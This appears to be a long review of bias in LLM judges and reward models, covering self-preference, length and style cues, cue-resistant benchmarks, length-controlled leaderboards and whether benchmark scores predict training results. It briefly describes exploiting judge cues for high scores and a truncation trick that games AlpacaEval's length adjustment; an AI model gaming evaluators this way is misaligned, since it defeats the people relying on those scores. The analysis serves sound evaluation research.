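The question is equally hard for the judge in both comparisons, and both wrong answers should lose. Only the difference between the two probabilities can therefore count as the judge's preference for its own text.

| Judge and task | Chose its own wrong or worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
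|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. A real effect remained for some judges, especially larger ones. On the summaries, where another model supplied the "correct" verdicts, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the inferior summary when it had written that summary itself.

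The remaining effect could still arise because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* compares this to marking a multiple-choice answer. A second copy of the same model is likely to reach the same answer and mark it correct, just as the same person would on another day. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own. The results were less precise than the main ones but consistent with them, so agreement on the final answer probably does not explain the remaining effect.

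#### Recognition or familiarity

The control does not distinguish recognition from familiarity, because both would make a judge favour its own wrong answer over another model's. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) replaced a few words with synonyms to make answers harder to recognise, which reduced self-preference. Both explanations fit this result, because the replacements also make the text less like what the judge would write. When Mahbub and Feng removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers, self-preference came back, perhaps because the judge also favours its own content.

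Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing by having each of ten models select 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference was close to zero among the eight judges that used the scale properly. Including the other two gave a small positive effect, although a further analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant effect.

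Chae and colleagues then told judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model", which was true half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.49, almost regardless of who had made them. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. Telling a judge who made a selection can therefore bias its scores, but this does not show that judges infer authorship when no label is present.

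When Ansari and colleagues showed the models' names, the average bias instead fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason is that a judge told "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect the name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Another is that the judges ranked eight answers together instead of scoring them one at a time. Most of the bias in that study was present without any names.

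Together, the experiments support a small residual preference for familiar text more strongly than they support self-recognition. Much of what earlier studies measured was either a correct verdict or a failure to recognise the right answer.

### Whether a bias raises or lowers agreement with humans

Bias experiments often stop at showing that a cue changes verdicts. Neither of the Marioriyad papers reports whether the changed verdicts agreed better or worse with human preferences. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a judge follows a cue on a share b of pairs and judges the rest properly. Then

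agreement = (1 − b) × a + b × q,

where a is the judge's agreement with humans when it ignores the cue, and q is the share of pairs in which humans preferred the answer with the cue.

If a is 70% and the judge follows the cue on 20% of pairs, agreement falls to 66% when q is 50% and rises to 74% when q is 90%. Agreement stays at 70% when q is 70%, so a cue that correlates with the labels raises agreement only if it predicts them better than the judgment it replaces. A cue can do this more easily if the judge follows it only when the judge would otherwise guess. On those pairs a is 50%, and any cue that matches the labels more than half the time will raise agreement.

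If the tester randomises the answer order, q is 50%, so position bias can only lower agreement or leave it unchanged. The same applies to labels assigned at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias would raise its agreement only if the tester usually put the better answer second.

A judge's preference for its own answers can raise or lower its agreement with human labels. When the judge's own model is the strongest in a test, choosing its own answer will often match the human label, but against stronger competitors the same preference lowers agreement. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a case in which length bias lowered agreement, since removing the effect of length from a judge's verdicts brought its ranking of chatbots closer to Arena's.

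Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether a reward model's preference for a cue helps it agree with people. They retrained reward models to resist each cue, then compared the original and retrained models with human votes. Training against lists increased disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, so the original preference for lists had helped. Training against jargon reduced disagreement by 17.1 points, and training against vagueness by 22.8, so those preferences had hurt.

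People preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in a sample of the reward models' training pairs where only one answer contained it. But in the controlled pairs, where little else differed, jargon tended to count against an answer. A preference for jargon could therefore help a model slightly on ordinary data when it would otherwise guess, without matching how people judge jargon itself. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed after the retraining, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the harm from jargon or the benefit from lists.

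Roytburg and colleagues also note that a known weakness of LLM judges is that they can be manipulated, so someone may be able to exploit a cue to get a high score.

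## Test sets and score adjustments that stop a cue from paying

The people who build a test set can choose pairs so that following a cue doesn't raise a judge's score. One way is to control q, the share of pairs in which the label favours the answer with the cue. If q is 50%, following the cue is no better than chance, and if q is lower, it is worse. They can also pair answers that hardly differ in the cue, so that a judge can't use it to choose between them.

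### Wrong answers that look better

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) lowered q to well below 50% in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. In the 319 "adversarial" pairs, the wrong answer tends to be more attractive.

Each of the 134 pairs in the largest adversarial group is built from two similar instructions that ask for different things. The right answer is a weak model's response to the original instruction, and that model is based on LLaMA-7B. The wrong answer is a response to the other instruction by a better writer, usually a stronger model. If the original instruction asks how to clean with vinegar, for example, the wrong answer might be a polished guide to cooking with it. Zeng and colleagues then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges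 based on ChatGPT, dropped the pair if most verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand. The 100 non-adversarial pairs in LLMBar, called "natural", come from existing preference data, which the team edited until one answer was objectively better.

| | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4, basic instructions | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best instructions | 96.0% | 82.8% |
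| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on LLM preferences | 68.0% | 31.1% |

The reward models' adversarial scores are far below 50%. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right about half the time, so these two must have preferred something that the wrong answers had more of. The expert figures come from only 80 pairs.

Adding a short list of rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised GPT-4's adversarial score from 73.1% to 80.8%. When GPT-4 was given the same rules and wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, it scored only 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the more attractive answer.

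LLMBar still lets a scorer exploit the opposite cue, clumsy writing. In the largest group, the right answer always comes from the weak model, so a scorer that preferred clumsy writing could do very well without reading the instruction. Some newer reward models appear to overcorrect for length, which would accidentally raise their LLMBar scores. The natural pairs offer some protection, but there are only 100 of them. The filtering also makes the test harder for ChatGPT and judges with similar weaknesses than for other judges.

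All these scores are for models from 2023. The Focus part of RewardBench 2, a newer test, adopts the off-topic answers but not the filtering, and the best reward models now score above 98% on it.

Challenge sets for translation evaluators work on the same principle. Each item has a source, a correct translation and a wrong one with a known fault, and the evaluator should score the correct one higher. In some items, the wrong translation is fluent but unrelated to the source. For "Non parliamo italiano", it might be "The museum opens at nine", and the correct translation could be slightly clumsy, such as "We not speak Italian". An evaluator that receives only the English would choose the museum sentence. But an evaluator can pass this test with a very rough comparison of meaning, and real translation systems seldom make such gross errors. A harder item would pair "We don't speak Italian" with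 "We don't speak Spanish", which is equally fluent and differs by one word. A translation-only evaluator should score about 50% on such pairs, provided that the wrong words are as common and natural as the right ones.

### Two answers from the same model

If one model writes both answers, recognising the author doesn't help a judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, kept those it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The labels come from answer keys and program tests, so they don't depend on what human raters find impressive.

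The team also found and removed a shortcut that their method had created. The automatic checker had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so a judge could have succeeded by spotting unusual formatting. The team had a second model, GPT-4o mini, check every answer and dropped any on which the two disagreed.

| Evaluator | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 56.6% |
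| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| Best reward model (Skywork, 27B) | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of 50%, which suits reward models but not LLM judges. Each LLM judge sees a pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts contradict each other. A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the right answer twice in only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order cannot affect it, and its chance level is 50%.

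This means the table doesn't establish that reward models are better than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers. Suppose each evaluator recognises the correct answer in some pairs and picks at random in the rest. The best reward model then recognises the correct answer in about 29% of pairs. For GPT-4o, which scored 56.6%, the figure is 13% if its random picks stay the same when the order changes, but 42% if it picks afresh each time. For the same reason, the specialised judges that scored between 25% and 40% may have performed at or slightly above chance, although Tan and colleagues say most of them performed well below random.

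When one model writes all the answers, it is at a disadvantage as a judge, because the test consists of questions on which it is unreliable. When the team built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs and 56.6% on its own, so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general, and the disadvantage explains only part of Claude's drop. Researchers still use both sets. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), for example, uses them and presents JudgeBench as a test where length and formatting help a judge little.

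The design doesn't fully support that description. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, but they can still differ in length. An incorrect answer from GPT-4o may be longer because it rambles, or shorter because it misses a step. Scoring a rule that always picks the shorter answer, and another that always picks the longer one, would show whether length predicts the labels.

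*JudgeBench* reports results for models up to early 2025. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions, for example 64.3% and 64.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models have since become much better at such questions, so the strongest judges of 2026 probably score well above 81%. If so, JudgeBench mainly measures whether a judge can solve the problem, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how the judge treats answers it cannot check.

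### Every style of right answer against every style of wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies the style of answers. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o in most cases, and GPT-4o produces three versions of each: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The test compares every right version with every wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt and roughly 12,000 across about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, programming and safety.

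The errors can be small. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons a judge gets right if it ignores content and always picks the more elaborate style, guessing when the styles match.

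| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer detailed | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Right answer with Markdown | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The judge is right in three cells, performs at chance in three and is wrong in three, so its average accuracy is (3 × 100 + 3 × 50 + 3 × 0)/9 = 50%. On ordinary preference data in which the better answer is the more elaborate one in 65% of pairs, the same judge would score 65%. A second judge that ignores style and picks the better answer 70% of the time on both tests would beat the style judge by 5 points on the ordinary data and by 20 points on the crossed data.

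Liu and colleagues report average accuracy for three groups of three cells. "Easy" accuracy covers the cells where the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy covers those where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy covers those where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
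| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how strongly style affects a model's choices. It is 42 points for the Skywork model, which had the highest average of the nearly 40 models in the study. The last two models, BTRM and SOLAR, have almost the same average, but BTRM's gap is 56 points towards elaborate answers and SOLAR's is 12 points towards plain ones. Liu and colleagues emphasise hard accuracy, but a judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on it. Developers should use the gap to detect a style bias and normal accuracy to measure how well a model recognises errors.

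Crossing the styles controls only the features that the designers varied, and small differences in length remain within each style. In the chat part, detailed right answers average 351 tokens and detailed wrong answers average 406. With Markdown, the averages are 423 and 489. A preference for shorter answers may therefore improve an evaluator's score when both answers have the same style. This cue should be much weaker in mathematics, where the lengths are almost equal.

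The safety part has two other cues, which model wrote the answer and whether the answer is a refusal. For 284 dangerous requests, the right answer is a refusal by GPT-4o and the wrong answer comes from a different model without safety training, so recognising the author helps. For 157 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the refusal is the wrong answer. A scorer that always preferred refusals would be right on 284 of the 441 prompts, or 64%. The best models score above 90% on this part, so they must do more than prefer refusals. The high safety scores also raise the overall average. The Skywork model, for example, scored 95.7% on safety but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming.

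These standings are from 2024. In 2025, a different team trained 17 reward models and tested them on RM-Bench. The best scored 71.2%, though the team built the models for controlled experiments and not to set a record.

### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts and answers from 20 models. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. This removes familiarity with the test material, a cue that the other designs ignore. Many benchmarks reuse public prompts, which a reward model may have trained on. Tan and colleagues suspect this is why the best reward models reached 97% on the reasoning part of the original RewardBench.

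For most prompts, the evaluator must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% it gives in a pairwise test. A weak cue also helps less. If a cue picks the right answer in 65% of pairs, and its values are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, it picks the right answer out of four about 41% of the time. That is 21% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 30% in the pairwise test.

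| Evaluator | Overall | Off-topic answers (Focus) | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 89.5 |

The overall score weights the six parts equally. If every prompt counted equally and the Ties part were left out, the Skywork model's score would rise to about 89%, which probably explains why Fein and colleagues reported 89.4% in 2026 for a Skywork model of this size.

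The precise-instructions part controls authorship most strictly, because all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Each prompt includes a condition that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". Malik and colleagues kept the model the same because otherwise a good answer that breaks the condition might be compared with a poor answer that meets it, and nobody could say which was better. This part is also the hardest for the leading evaluators.

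The Ties part targets arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would lose credit.

Other parts of the test set do not rule out cues. In the factual part, a little over half of the material comes from models told to make subtle mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that these mistakes were easier to detect than natural ones, so reward models may be recognising some trace of deliberate error, which would not help them with ordinary answers. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled this part. The team discarded the items on which the two disagreed, about 30%, but any mistakes they share remain in the labels.

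Each item in the safety part of RewardBench 2 has one answer that at least partly declines the request and three that comply. A scorer that always favoured refusals could do very well on all 450 prompts. It would do badly on the harmless prompts in RM-Bench, so a high safety score on RewardBench 2 is more convincing if the scorer also does well on those.

#### Reward models' lean towards their base model's text

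Malik and colleagues used text from many models partly because they had also found that a reward model tends to give higher scores to text written by its base model, the language model it started from.

To measure this, they had reward models rank eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts, then compared three groups of them, built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. All the groups scored the same answers, so answer quality could not explain differences between their rankings. Each group ranked the answers from its own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did. This tendency remained when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data. The training data also had an effect, since models trained on the Tülu preference data ranked Tülu's answers higher than models trained on other data did.

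This bias can distort a test if one model family supplies most of the right answers. If the right answers came mainly from Llama and the wrong ones from Qwen, reward models built on Llama would have an advantage. Using answers from many models should even this out over the whole test, but not within each item, where a Llama answer may still be compared with three answers from other models. In JudgeBench, both answers come from the same model, so a bias towards that model cancels out. The same is true of the RM-Bench pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers.

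### Rewriting the prompt so that each style is right once

All of these tests assume that a good answer to a prompt is good for everyone. But some users want a short technical answer and others a long informal one, so style can be part of the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adjusts to such requests. Its method also ensures that no cue in the answer alone helps a model score well.

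Each of the 1,097 items has four answers in clearly different styles, which vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. A language model reads the four answers and writes four new prompts, each meant to make a different answer the best choice. In one item about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer goes with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

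Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and scores the four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1. The answer it scores highest is right for one of the four prompts, so it picks the best answer 25% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, each pair of answers appears twice, with a different answer correct each time. The model gets exactly one of the two comparisons right, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. The result would be the same whether the scores reflected length, authorship, bold text or anything else in the answers. Mao and colleagues used a similar method when they copied preference pairs, gave the copies an opposite instruction about length, and reversed the labels.

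| Evaluator | Pairwise | Best of four | Same ranking after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ranking all four | 58.23 | 36.84 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, scoring one at a time | 43.77 | 20.02 | 44.45 |

The best of the 24 evaluators were right on about 70% of pairs and picked the best of four answers slightly less than half the time. So evaluators use the prompt, but not reliably. The last row is below chance because Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, and a judge that scores one answer at a time often gives several answers the same score. Its low accuracy may therefore be due more to coarse scores than to style.

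The final column shows how often an evaluator gave the same ranking for three phrasings of one prompt. A high figure does not by itself show good judgment, because the reward model that ignores the prompt would score 100% while picking the best answer only 25% of the time. Two models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward output, come closer to this pattern than the Skywork model does. They kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases but picked the best answer only about 30% of the time.

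RMGAP blocks cues in the answer but not cues in how the answer relates to the prompt. The model that wrote each prompt was given the matching answer and may have reused some of its words. A scorer that counted shared words might then beat 50% without understanding the request. Zhou and Li also had people check only a random fifth of the items, and some prompts may suit two answers equally well. Part of the gap between 70% and 100% could therefore come from the test itself.

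### Adjusting for length after the verdicts

Building new pairs takes a lot of work and cannot correct scores already published on a leaderboard. An alternative is to estimate how much a cue influenced the existing verdicts and subtract that influence.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts scores for length in AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval's developers originally made no such adjustment because human raters also favoured longer answers. But this let chatbots gain far more from length than human preferences would justify. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be verbose raised its win rate against its standard answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

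The adjustment models the probability that chatbot m beats the baseline b on instruction x as

σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(d) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ).

The θ terms are the general strengths of the chatbot and the baseline. The number d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge for this chatbot. The function tanh levels off at 1, so making a very long answer longer has little further effect. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than the other, where γₓ is the difficulty and the ψ terms are each model's sensitivity to it. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

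For example, suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to 0.4, φ is 1, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Then the length term, φ × tanh(1), is about 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(1.16) ≈ 76%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.4) ≈ 60%.

| | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
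| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The adjusted rates still vary, but they needn't all be equal, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

The leaderboard changed considerably. A GPT-4 model from June 2023, with short answers averaging 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model with answers averaging 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (a voting site now called Arena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the comparison covers only 38 chatbots and the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tend to like longer answers, so removing the effect of length could easily have lowered the correlation. The rise suggests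 that length influenced the LLM judge more than it influenced the voters.

### When the adjustment removes real quality

The main objection is that φ measures everything that goes with length, including useful content. In the example, suppose 0.40 of the 0.76 came from facts in the longer answer and 0.36 from length itself. A fair adjustment would remove only the 0.36, leaving σ(0.80) ≈ 69%. The regression removes all 0.76, which gives 60%. It cannot separate the two parts because its inputs include the length of each answer but not the facts in it.

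Dubois and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers always lost and the long ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% with almost no effect on honest entries, but that is still more than three times the original rate for answers that would be useless to most readers.

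LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar adjustment for the human votes on Chatbot Arena, which the group ran at the time. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry method, so the probability that A beats B becomes

σ(strength of A − strength of B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …).

Each z is the standardised difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of Markdown headings, and each β is that feature's effect on voters. The adjusted leaderboard ranks chatbots by their strengths alone. Because the formula gives each chatbot its own strength, it does not simply treat the success of good chatbots that write long answers as an effect of length. Similarly accounting for which chatbot wrote each answer sharply reduced the apparent effect of bold text in the French arena data.

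In a 2025 version, the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. If a chatbot's answers are always one standard deviation longer than its rival's and it wins 60% of votes, its advantage is 0.405 in log-odds. Subtracting the length coefficient leaves 0.167, which is a win rate of 54%. Adjusting for the same difference in headings instead would lower the win rate by less than one percentage point.

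That version also controls for emoji and for how positive an answer sounds, which the original left out. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, caution that a positive tone may go along with better answers, in which case the adjustment would penalise quality. Such adjustments can only remove the effects of features that someone has measured, so flattery and jargon would need their own terms in the regression.

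Researchers often test evaluators against human votes, so adjusting those votes for length can also change how well an evaluator scores. An LLM judge whose verdicts favor longer answers as much as the voters' do would agree well with the original leaderboard and less well with the adjusted one. Whether that drop is fair depends on why the voters preferred the longer answers.

Controlled rewrites could help answer that question. If people compared answers with padded copies that added no information, their votes would give an estimate of the effect of length alone. Leaderboards could then subtract that estimate instead of the full coefficient. In the worked example, this would leave the chatbot at 69% rather than 60%.

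## Whether cue-resistant tests pick evaluators that work better in use

Developers use evaluators for jobs such as training a chatbot, picking the best of several answers, filtering data or comparing translation systems. The most direct way to check a test of evaluators is to use several evaluators for the same job and see whether the one that scored highest on the test gives the best results. Researchers seldom do this, because it can mean training many models and collecting thousands of human judgments.

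### Reward models judged by the chatbots they train

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* was an early large attempt. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes with an experiment on nine reward models and one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the answer it scored highest on each prompt with another of the 16 and trained a copy of the chatbot on these pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

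| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Adjusted for length and Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (original chatbot) | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1170 |

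The largest lead over the original chatbot was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the last four reward models made no clear difference.

The benchmark has two kinds of test pairs. One kind comes from 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots. An evaluator could score better on these by recognising the author or sharing the voters' taste in style. The other kind pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same chatbot, with labels from answer keys and program tests. These pairs give evaluators fewer cues to exploit. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently prefers longer answers, was right on only 46% of them.

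Accuracy on the votes nevertheless predicted the Arena scores better than accuracy on the right-and-wrong pairs did. One possible reason is that Arena users supplied both the votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained chatbots, so rewarding any cue that sways them would raise accuracy on the votes as well as Arena scores. The last column of the table partly tests this by adjusting for length and Markdown. The adjustment reduced Athene 70B's lead over the original chatbot only from 38 points to 32. The correlations for the vote-based measures fell slightly, and those for the right-and-wrong pairs did not change. Length and formatting therefore explain little of the result, but voters may share other tastes that the adjustment doesn't remove.

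The researchers also compared each reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking. This system-level agreement barely correlated with the later Arena scores. That makes sense because in DPO a reward model compares answers from a single chatbot, so the ability to rank chatbots doesn't help.

The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and the Arena scores. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.80, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weakness. But with nine reward models and a measured correlation of 0.77, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also had many measures to choose from.

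The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because the researchers had picked reward models that already scored well on it, and the order among the best may be mostly noise. RM-Bench, which compares right and wrong answers across different combinations of styles, does not obviously do better. The Skywork Llama model had the highest average on RM-Bench and Nemotron was less than a point behind, yet neither improved the chatbot. Two cases are too few to reject the design, but they show that a good score on a cue-resistant test doesn't guarantee a good result in training.

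### Later comparisons

RM-Bench has more support as a guide to best-of-N selection. Liu and colleagues used several reward models to choose among answers from Tülu 2 13B and found that those with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger gains in programming and mathematics. They did not run the same comparison with a test that leaves style uncontrolled, so the result does not show that controlling style made RM-Bench more predictive.

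Malik and colleagues likewise found that RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N results closely. The scores predicted results less well for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers and learns from their rewards. A high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model lineage than the chatbot. A benchmark that scores every reward model on the same fixed answers cannot detect this problem, because the problem depends on which chatbot the reward model is used to train.

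A test may also predict training results better if it checks the judge's reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the models' verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the quality of the chatbots trained with them. A stricter score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947. The verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with chatbot quality. Still, the result suggests that some correct verdicts rest on cues, and that such verdicts are poor training signals.

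*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, reports much weaker links. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-N results and 0.37 with their PPO results. For two rival benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were compared. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of significance, so these figures cannot establish which benchmark is best.

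### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, avoids training altogether and measures the choices directly. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the highest-scoring answer with stored reference scores. The measure is

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick),

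where each term is an average reference score. If the four answers to a prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score must pick at random and recovers nothing.

GPT-5's pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Its correlation within prompts was only 0.27, and it recovered 21% of the possible gain. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

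The gap arises because 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. By the square-root formula, a scorer that gave every response its prompt's average score would have a pooled correlation of 0.90 but a recovery of zero. A developer who chose a judge by pooled correlation would pick this scorer over GPT-5.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied only 16%. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Both recovery figures are higher than they would be on ordinary answers, because some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

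### Choosing answers from a pool

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They score answers to thousands of prompts and keep, say, the top 30% across all prompts. This requires comparing answers to different prompts, which grouping by item excludes by design.

An invented example with two prompts shows the difference.

| | Human rating | Score | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|
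| Prompt 1, answer A | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

Keeping the two highest scores selects A and B, with an average rating of 3.5. After the subtraction, the same rule selects A and C, with an average of 3. Yet A still beats B and C still beats D, so every test that compares answers to the same prompt gives both sets of scores the same result. Adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the rankings within prompts unchanged but can change which answers are kept. The usual training formula for reward models uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine these constants either.

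Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built Poolwise to test this use. It keeps a fixed share of a pool of answers, averages the human ratings of those it kept, and reports within-prompt accuracy separately. Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four answers each, and they kept the top 30%, or 454 answers.

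#### Removing the prompt averages

The first experiment adjusted the scores of six existing reward models by subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. For each estimate, two small language models wrote 12 further answers to the prompt, and the reward model scored them.

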